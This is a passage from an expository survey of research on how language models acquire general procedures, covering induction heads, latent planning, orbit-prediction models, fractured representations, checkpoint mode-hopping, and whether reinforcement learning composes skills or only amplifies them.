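Bloem tested the idea by passing random characters through random neural networks and training a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger versions did better. It had learned something about finding patterns in general, although its training data had no subject.

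The abilities that transfer are fairly specific. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained very small models on simple algorithmic data, then trained them on separate test tasks. Pretraining on balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. Data from a cellular automaton helped most with adding numbers written backwards. The benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the best pretraining data, which kept the same tokens but removed the structure.

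They also combined two of these models. They took the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, from a model that had practised removing duplicates. The other main layers came from one trained on a cellular automaton. After training on each task, the combined model did better on all four tests than a model without any warm-up:

| Test task | Accuracy without warm-up | Accuracy of the combined model |
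|---|---|---|
| Finding an item in a list | 11.3% | 94.4% |
| Addition | 59.1% | 80.3% |
| Addition with digits reversed | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Sorting | 82.7% | 99.4% |

An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that abstract data prepared a model for multiplication better than web text did. Lee and colleagues found that training on their cellular automata produced many *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that the same thing will follow it again. Models with the warm-up had 22 times as many candidate induction heads as models with random weights. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, so at least one of the reusable parts credited to human text can form without human text.

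Researchers disagree about how much abstract warm-ups help in realistic training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit depends on how the comparison model's initial weights are set, and shrinks with more human text. Even with only 100 million tokens of human text, training on that text several times beat every abstract warm-up in the study.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They found gains in models of 500 million to 7 billion weights, and at 3 billion weights the model needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of ordinary training. The gains came from the models getting better at retrieving information from far back in a text, with no consistent sign that they had learned anything about grammar. Their largest training runs used 100 billion tokens, under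 1% of what the largest K2-Horizon model received, so the advantage could still fade at full scale.

Abstract data can also teach a model to carry out long procedures. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 59.5 million weights to run random programs in MicroPy, a simple language that can express any computation. The training data showed each step of a program's execution, and separate software deleted completed steps to save space. The training programs took at most 128 lines to execute, but the model then ran programs written by people that took up to 7,552 lines, without any wrong tokens. These included binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles.

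So human creativity isn't the only source of retrieval, rule-finding or accurate step-by-step work. We learn less from these experiments about the habits in Countdown. MicroPy has a backtracking instruction that tries one option, undoes its effects if it fails and moves on to another. But a MicroPy program specifies when to do this, while Qwen had to choose when to backtrack. To test whether abstract data can teach a model to make that choice, one could first train Llama on random programs instead of the enriched web pages, then repeat the Countdown training.

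## Does prediction build general procedures or a patchwork?

Even if a model learned to backtrack on random programs and then used the habit in Countdown, it might have a separate trick for each kind of problem rather than one general procedure. Test scores often can't reveal the difference, because enough tricks can cover a whole test. But the difference matters for an open-ended learner, which keeps meeting new problems where tricks that fit only old ones won't help. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained models and given them tasks on which a trick and a general procedure lead to different answers.

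### How an induction head continues a pattern

Induction heads carry out a procedure that works on text a model has never seen. If a story introduces a character called Zorbin Falk and later mentions "Zorbin", a transformer can predict "Falk" even though the name is invented and so can't be recalled from training text.

For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, its *internal state*, and updates it layer by layer. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head calculates a *query*, which describes the information to look for. It also calculates a *key*, which describes what the position has to offer, and a *value*, which is the information to pass on. The head compares the current query with the keys at earlier positions and copies mostly from the best matches. If each name is one token, two heads in different layers can complete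 the name:

1. In an early layer, a head copies each token's identity to the position after it. The internal state at "Falk" now records that the previous token was "Zorbin".
2. In a later layer, at the second "Zorbin", another head's query matches earlier positions whose previous token was "Zorbin". The best match is "Falk".
3. That head copies "Falk" from the matching position, which raises its probability as the next token.

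The second of these heads is the induction head. It can complete any repeated pair of tokens with the same weights, so it is a reusable procedure rather than a stored answer. But the procedure is modest, because repeating what came before is often wrong.

### Fitting a rule to examples in the prompt

If a prompt gives the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6 and then asks about 4, an induction head can't copy the answer, because 8 hasn't appeared. The model has to find a rule while its weights stay fixed. Attention can do this too, at least in simple cases. Assume the rule has the form $y = wx$. Start with $w = 0$ and make one adjustment to $w$ of the kind that training makes to a network's weights, with step size $\eta$. This gives $w = \eta\sum_i x_i y_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

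$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i (x_i x)\, y_i$$

A simplified attention head can calculate this sum directly. The earlier answers $y_i$ are the values, and each product $x_i x$ measures how well an earlier key matches the current query. With $\eta = 1/14$, the three examples contribute 8/14, 32/14 and 72/14, which add up to 8.

So a network with fixed weights can contain a small learning algorithm. This doesn't show that language models use this particular one, and they may well use several. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts induction heads with *function vector heads*, which earlier researchers linked to inferring a task from examples. A model can contain both, and they can favor different answers to the same prompt.

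### Preparing for later tokens

In the first step of the induction procedure, the model records at "Falk" that the previous token was "Zorbin". This is odd for a system trained to predict the next token, because the record does little to help predict the word after "Falk". It becomes useful only when "Zorbin" appears again, perhaps pages later.

In March 2026, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explained how such features form. A *feature* is a piece of information that one can read off the internal state. They divided the training signal that shapes the features at any one position into three parts:

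$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

- The *direct* part comes from predicting the very next token.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from errors on later tokens. Attention lets later positions use information from earlier ones, so training also adjusts what the earlier positions record.
- The *shared* part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful in one place also appears in places where it isn't.

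To see how much pre-caching matters, the team used *myopic training*, which blocks that part of the signal. Small models trained this way couldn't learn a task that, much like an induction head, needs two attention steps. On simple children's stories, their loss was 3.29, against 2.53 for normally trained models. This means the myopic models gave the right token less than half the probability that the normal ones did, by geometric mean. But the two kinds of model represented grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, about equally well.

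Next-token training rewards a model for preparing for later tokens when that preparation helps predict them. This answers the common objection that such training can't teach preparation because it rewards only getting the next token right. But a model can earn this reward without planning. In Gemma 2, a larger language model, Rofin and colleagues found that pre-cached features contributed less than direct ones to predicting tokens further ahead. Some of what helps a model predict the next word also helps with the words after it, so its state can predict its future output even if it isn't planning ahead.

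### Planning a rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning, since a model's output can be predictable without a plan, as when it always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model must represent a future word in a way that causes it to write that word later (*forward planning*), and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to that word (*backward planning*). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", but it would probably write "is" anyway, so this would be forward planning only.

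The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model began its line, although they had guessed that it wrote word by word with little forethought. Changing those features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so the experiment met both conditions. It doesn't show that pretraining alone taught the model to plan ahead, because Claude had also gone through post-training.

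Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in the openly available Qwen-3 models, starting with an easier test. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" over 80% of the time when it was correct, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger made it more likely. These changes had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which the models usually chose by default.

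The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often got "an" wrong, even though they had planning features too. When they failed, far fewer of these features were active. This looks more like an existing procedure that doesn't start reliably than a missing one.

Rhymes were much harder. The larger Qwen models completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme and often selected the rhyme ahead of time, but they rarely shaped the rest of the line around it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported more positive results. Across the models they tested, they could change the sound of a rhyme or the answer to a question by *steering*, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state.

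Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a network where researchers can only read information about the coming rhyme and places where replacing that information changes the rhyme. Even if the internal state after "fright" shows that the next line will end in "night", the model may not choose "night" until it reaches the end of that line.

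There is good evidence that some language models plan a few words ahead. Planning a proof differs because the useful intermediate steps may be unknown, and there may be no familiar target, such as the word "rabbit", to work back from.

### Completing a riddle and inventing one

Next-token training may also make some kinds of planning hard to learn. In 2025, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it did worse on toy creative tasks than training models to predict further ahead. Rofin and colleagues cite this as part of the evidence that next-token prediction can cause shortcuts and a lack of creativity, and that training on several tokens at once reduces these problems.

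A riddle shows how this could happen. Someone who invents "What has keys but opens no locks? A piano" probably thinks of the piano first. In training, the model always has the real text so far, so it can learn to predict "locks" from "keys" and "piano" from the whole question. Only the choice of "keys" requires planning for the piano, and the loss on that word stays high anyway because thousands of riddles begin with "What has". Training therefore rewards completing riddles much more than inventing them. When the model writes its own riddle, it may choose a promising opening that no good answer fits. Training a model to predict the whole riddle at once would give more reward for choosing the piano early.

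Toy tasks can't show how much this matters in a large model. The rhyming experiment shows that next-token training doesn't always prevent this kind of planning. But an author who writes couplets leaves thousands of rhymes for a model to learn from, which is more of a pattern than original ideas leave.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

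Their model had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. The team then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A model that had learned Newton's law should need few examples, because force depends simply on masses and distance:

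$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The predicted forces were poor. After fine-tuning the model on more solar systems, the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

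The comparison isn't quite fair, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a record of its positions reveals little about that mass. But this difference doesn't explain why some of the formulas left out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

The same researchers found a similar gap in models trained on Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's pieces. The models nearly always chose legal moves. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the model had kept track of enough to predict the next move.

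Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. Their own Othello model received a direct training signal to represent the squares that affected which moves were legal next. For the other squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, so the model learned them only through pre-caching and shared weights. It represented those squares less reliably, though still better than chance.

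Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit experiment had made the physics needlessly hard to learn. It divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, which start training as unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

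The result depended on how much of the past the model could use. With 100 previous positions, its internal state contained an almost perfect description of each ellipse, as in Kepler's account. With only two, it contained an almost perfect record of the gravitational force ($R^2$ of about 0.999, against 0.9 with the longer history). A standard approximation helps to explain why:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

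Here $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the sun's pull. A model that has only two positions can extend the straight line, but it also needs the sun's pull to predict how the path curves.

A transformer can learn something like Newton's law from prediction. But the researchers chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and they knew to look for force inside the model. The version that learned Kepler's ellipses also made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less, so someone choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked that version over the Newtonian one.

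This is a more serious problem for the view that prediction is enough than a patchwork of bad rules would be. An ellipse is a general and accurate description of a planet's path, but it doesn't describe how that path changes when a second star passes by. A model can reach a low loss on ordinary orbits without learning this.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The orbit model's weakness appeared when researchers gave it a new task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still differ greatly in what they could do next.

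Each of their networks draws a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and returns a color. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which shows everything the network can do. The researchers can also plot each neuron's activity as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the result.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary program altered the networks that generated those pictures to make the next set. Visitors had no set target, so they could follow whatever looked interesting. One line of pictures eventually led to a skull.

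To make the second network, the team rearranged the first into standard layers without changing its calculations, then replaced its weights with random ones. They trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but they are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has jumbled patterns that become symmetric only in the final layer.

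Varying one weight at a time shows why this might matter. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways and almost always breaks its symmetry.

For example, suppose a network draws a face by first calculating how far each pixel is from the vertical center line, ignoring which side it is on. Everything the network builds from that number is symmetric, so changing a later weight moves both eyes together. Another network could draw exactly the same face using a separate formula for each eye. Changing a weight in one formula would then move only that eye.

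Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because a single idea, such as symmetry, exists in several disconnected versions, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both faults.

They think the order of learning is a large part of the cause. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a face, so later pictures inherited the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished skull from the start. Language models are also trained on calculus and simple arithmetic at the same time, so they might learn a separate way of doing arithmetic for calculus before they have a general one to reuse.

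### From the skull to large models

A language model with this problem might do well on tests and still be bad at building on what it has learned. If it had separate procedures for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a faster method in one wouldn't help with the other. Kumar and colleagues expect the worst effects at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to make up for a missing general rule.

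Their evidence from large models is suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed to do the same with words. Behavior like this could come from separate procedures for different subjects, or from one procedure that works less well on some inputs. Only examining the model's internals would show which.

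Looking inside a model can give a mixed answer, because a procedure can be made of narrow rules and still be reusable. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the rough size of the total and partly by using a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum must end in 5. Kumar and colleagues cite this kind of addition as a collection of shortcuts. But the same feature is also active when the model predicts the end time of an astronomical observation, or the publication year of a journal's 36th volume. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

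Kumar and colleagues don't claim the skull experiment shows that gradient descent must always produce this disorder, or that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They also don't offer a fix. They accept that more data might merge the separate versions of an idea, and suggest testing this by training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more.

In the skull experiment, the second network had little reason to share anything between the two halves of a single picture, because it had enough room to store both. A language model has far too little storage to memorize its training text, so it gains much more from reusing a rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can produce good output despite internal disorder than that large models are equally disordered.

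People's preference for symmetric pictures may also explain part of the result. An earlier experiment used the same evolutionary program but gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets instead of having people choose. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the evolutionary method alone wasn't enough to produce the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of having no target from the effect of the visitors' good taste.

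Two later works develop the hypothesis without testing it in a large model. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem. Many internal arrangements can fit the same data equally well, so training on accuracy alone does little to favour a tidy one. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, argue that creativity depends on understanding the path that led to an idea. This is close to the sceptics' complaint that finished text leaves out the path, but it adds the worry that even text that included every step might not help much if a model learned all the steps at once.

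### Switching during pretraining

In a September 2026 study, Wen and colleagues found that general solutions can come and go during pretraining. The hope that more data will replace a model's patchwork with general solutions assumes that these tend to stay once formed. The researchers tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, mainly from two Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. They designed six kinds of test in which following a shallow pattern gives one answer and doing the real task gives another.

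In one test, the prompt lists sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the subtraction answers 8, while one that continues the count gives the next number. Another test reverses the labels on film reviews, so that the examples call good reviews negative, and checks whether the model follows the examples or the labels' usual meanings. A third uses well-known trick questions, such as the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, although 10 cents is tempting.

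The larger model didn't improve steadily. Its accuracy on the counting test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers call this *mode-hopping*. Ordinary test scores stayed stable throughout.

Several simple explanations don't account for the switches. They also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to each answer, so they didn't depend on scoring answers as right or wrong. One further training step made almost no difference, so a single unlucky update didn't cause them. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but didn't stop it.

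Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow solutions compete for a network's limited capacity, and that recent training text can change which one the network uses. They tested this on the counting task by continuing the larger model's pretraining on three selections of text. With random text, the model kept switching between copying and doing the sums. The other two selections had each favored one of these methods earlier in pretraining, and the model kept using whichever method its text had favored. This supports their explanation, but only for one task and one model.

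The smaller model often gave the shallow answer throughout pretraining. The larger one gave the general answer more often, but still suddenly stopped doing so, usually on harder tasks. A checkpoint that did well on one set of film reviews didn't necessarily do well on another, although results agreed more closely in the larger model. So the models seem to have many loosely connected switches between shallow and general answers, rather than one.

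The switching also affected a fine-tuning test very similar to Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with an unnamed function, so whether a model appears able to infer such a function can depend on which checkpoint the researchers used.

Choosing a checkpoint by these tests led to better results after further training. The team picked one checkpoint that did consistently well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, then gave both the same further training in mathematics. The first scored 36.3% and the second 29.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. After general post-training, the first also scored 53% against 21% on resisting attacks that write the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It also generalized better than the final pretraining checkpoint, which had trained on more text.

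These results come from a few checkpoints of one model, so they don't show how reliable the method is. But they suggest that a base model's loss and test scores can leave out something that matters for later training.

### What would tell the two pictures apart

A large model can evidently contain general procedures, narrow tricks and things in between. The more useful question is how many separate mechanisms it has for the same idea, and whether that number falls as models grow.

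To test whether a model has one general procedure for addition, researchers could find the features it uses to add in calculus problems, switch them off, and then give it physics problems and shopping bills. If addition failed everywhere and nothing else got worse, the model would have a single, separate procedure for it. If the model still added the shopping bills correctly, it would have at least two. If its grammar got worse, addition would share features with grammar. Researchers would need to check the result across many prompts, because models can have backup mechanisms that start working only when the main one fails.

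Another test is to fine-tune the model on a new way of doing arithmetic, using only calculus problems, and see whether it uses the new method in physics. This is closer to testing what an open-ended learner needs, since such a learner has to improve its procedures as well as use them. A model could pass the damage test and fail this one if fine-tuning added a separate method for calculus and left the shared procedure unchanged.

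Repeating both tests on models of different sizes would show whether larger models rely more on general procedures. If they do, results on different versions of the same task should agree more as size increases, and the sudden switches should become rare even on hard tasks. If larger models mainly learn more tricks, the failures should keep moving to subjects with less training text.

The skull experiment could test that last possibility by training a network on thousands of symmetric skulls and only three butterflies, then varying its weights. If the wings change together, and the same weights control the skulls' symmetry, the network has transferred a rule from a subject with plenty of data to one with almost none. If each wing changes independently, training on more skulls won't improve the network's butterflies.

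## Does reinforcement learning assemble the parts or only amplify them?

A base model must combine whatever general procedures and narrow tricks it contains to solve a whole problem. On the middle view, reinforcement learning is one way to teach it to do this. Other researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model give its best existing answers more often, in which case pretraining would set the limit on what the finished model can do. The limit could be much higher if reinforcement learning can combine pieces into solutions that the base model practically never finds.

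### When the base model catches up

Researchers usually study this by giving both models many attempts at the same problem. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem an average of once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail if it gets only one, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 4,600. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, and pass@k for a large $k$ gives some idea of whether it can solve it at all.

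*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had up to 32 billion weights, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

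For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. It scores 5% with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves all ten. After reinforcement learning, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three, so it scores 70% however many attempts it gets. In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

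Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 63% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and for five of the six AIME questions that the researchers could judge. The sample is small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

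Yue and colleagues also tested a model that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. It beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. So the base model could gain abilities that reinforcement learning had not added. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current reinforcement learning methods. They think better exploration, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns, might give a different result.

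### How the pretraining mix decides what wins

Yue and colleagues worked with models whose pretraining data they had not chosen. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch. The pretraining text included three collections of worked mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as code, each in its own recognizable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell which collection an answer resembled.

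During reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the models quickly settled on one of three styles. One small model dropped the other two before finishing its first pass through the training problems, which was when its accuracy rose most. Its score with 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training.

Reinforcement learning usually favored the most accurate style, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, then switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. The team then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining text. The new model started with a similar mixture of styles, and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant and the final score was lower. Reinforcement learning can therefore entrench a style from pretraining even when the model has a more accurate one.

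Training on the school problems also improved the models' results on harder problems, so it changed more than their style. The experiment shows that pretraining strongly influences which methods survive reinforcement learning, but it wasn't designed to test whether a model can combine two methods into a third.

### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model simple operations on strings of letters by next-token prediction, without showing it how to apply one operation to the result of another. For example, if $g$ doubles the last letter and $f$ reverses the string, then for $x$ = "abc", $g(x)$ is "abcc" and $f(g(x))$ is "ccba".

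Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single operations made a model better at those operations but did not teach it to combine them. When the model was rewarded for simple combinations, it learned to produce them and went on to solve more complex ones. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. They also argue that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning only on tasks where the base models already do fairly well when given many attempts.

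Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used questions about invented people. To answer them, a model has to combine facts it learned in training with new facts in the prompt. A question might ask for the job of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the rest. The researchers trained some models on such combined questions, and others on the two skills separately:

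| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

The models trained directly on the task had mostly learned particular chains. The team then applied reinforcement learning, using 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned the skills separately almost doubled its scores at all three levels. Models that started with similar scores after seeing a small share of the combined questions hardly improved, and models with only one of the two skills still did poorly on new chains. On the hardest questions, the best model's score rose from 24% but stayed below 50%, so reinforcement learning only partly closed the gap in this run.

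The trained model's lead also lasted when both versions had 512 attempts, whereas models trained directly on the task had lost their lead by 32 attempts. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, its first error initially came on average 18.5% of the way through the chain, usually in reading the prompt. After training, the first error came 71.8% of the way through, usually because the model failed to recall a fact. The model had become much better at combining the two skills but was still limited by its recall of facts.

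### Watching new shortcuts form

A trained model's answers don't usually show whether it has built a new procedure or found one it already had. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language in which software can check every step. The language's rules let a model replace certain groups of letters with a single letter. The model was pretrained on long chains that applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded based only on that final letter.

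On the harder problems, even the shortest step-by-step solution doesn't fit in 256 tokens, so the model has to combine several steps into one. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" directly. The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems in the two hardest groups and solved none. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems like these within 16 attempts.

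At first the model just got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 they were more common than single steps. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

The team compared this with a simpler method, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. This improved faster at first and then stopped improving. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. Their explanation lies in how the reinforcement learning method, called *GRPO*, learns from failures. GRPO makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem. Suppose $n$ of them succeed, and some pattern appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Training then changes the pattern's probability in proportion to

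$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is $1/2 - 5/6$, which is negative, so the model learns to avoid the shortcut. A model trained only to imitate successes learns to copy the shortcut, because it appears in half of the training examples.

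These results came from an artificial language and depended on how pretraining had organized the single steps. But Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when they trained it to simplify logical circuits. It learned valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts, including one that the training problems never required.

### Combinations that still fail

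Other experiments show how uneven this ability is. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised separate mathematical skills with reinforcement learning and often scored above 69% on them. They improved little on problems that combined two of the skills, and stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

Programming gave a better result. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing simulations of moving or rotating objects and boxes, with one feature in each simulation. Its success rate on unseen combinations of features rose from almost zero to 60–70%. The researchers suggest that combining features is easier in a program because it mostly means merging two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new approach. The model's success rate also stayed near zero on simulations that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with special repeating paths.

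*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills didn't reliably help with combined tasks, while practice on combined tasks improved both the separate skills and the combined tasks. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that their model learned to combine operations only when earning the reward required it.

How easily a model learns to combine skills also depends on the form of the combination. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, the number game in which Llama needed examples of backtracking before it improved much. The models learned to build types of expression they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones, and expressions with most of their structure on the right,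 such as a − (b ÷ (c − d)), stayed difficult. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write "a −" before it has worked out what to subtract.

### Three starting points

Qu proposed that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started from different states. Qu takes two measurements before reinforcement learning begins: how often the model produces a complete solution, and how well it carries out each step when told which one to do. These suggest three situations:

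- *Amplification*: the model has the necessary pieces and sometimes solves the whole problem. Reinforcement learning makes the successes more frequent.
- *Composition-limited*: the model can do every step but almost never produces a complete solution.
- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks at least one piece, so it needs other training first.

Suppose a model can do every step of a five-step problem but chooses the right next step only one time in 20. Its chance of a complete solution is $(1/20)^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. If training consists of 64 attempts at each of 2,000 such problems, the chance of at least one success is about 4%. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from them.

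The same model solves a two-step problem one time in 400, which gives about 320 successes in the same number of attempts. If practice on two-step problems raises its chance of choosing each step correctly to one in two, it will solve the five-step problem about one time in 32. This would explain why rewarding simple combinations helped Yuan and colleagues' model with harder ones.

It also shows that part of the dispute is about the word "amplification". Raising the probability of a solution from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 32 can be called amplification, because the base model could already produce one, but in practice nobody would have got a solution from it.

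Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. $F$ moves the first digit to the end, and $G$ adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Each problem combined two to four operations. These are the results for one of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, on 150 new problems:

| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
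|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $F$ and $G$ separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $F$ and $G$, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| $F$ and $G$, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Knowing both operations perfectly was not enough for the model to combine them. After training on 100 worked examples of the combination, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then raised both scores substantially. After 300 examples, it could already solve most problems when given 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.

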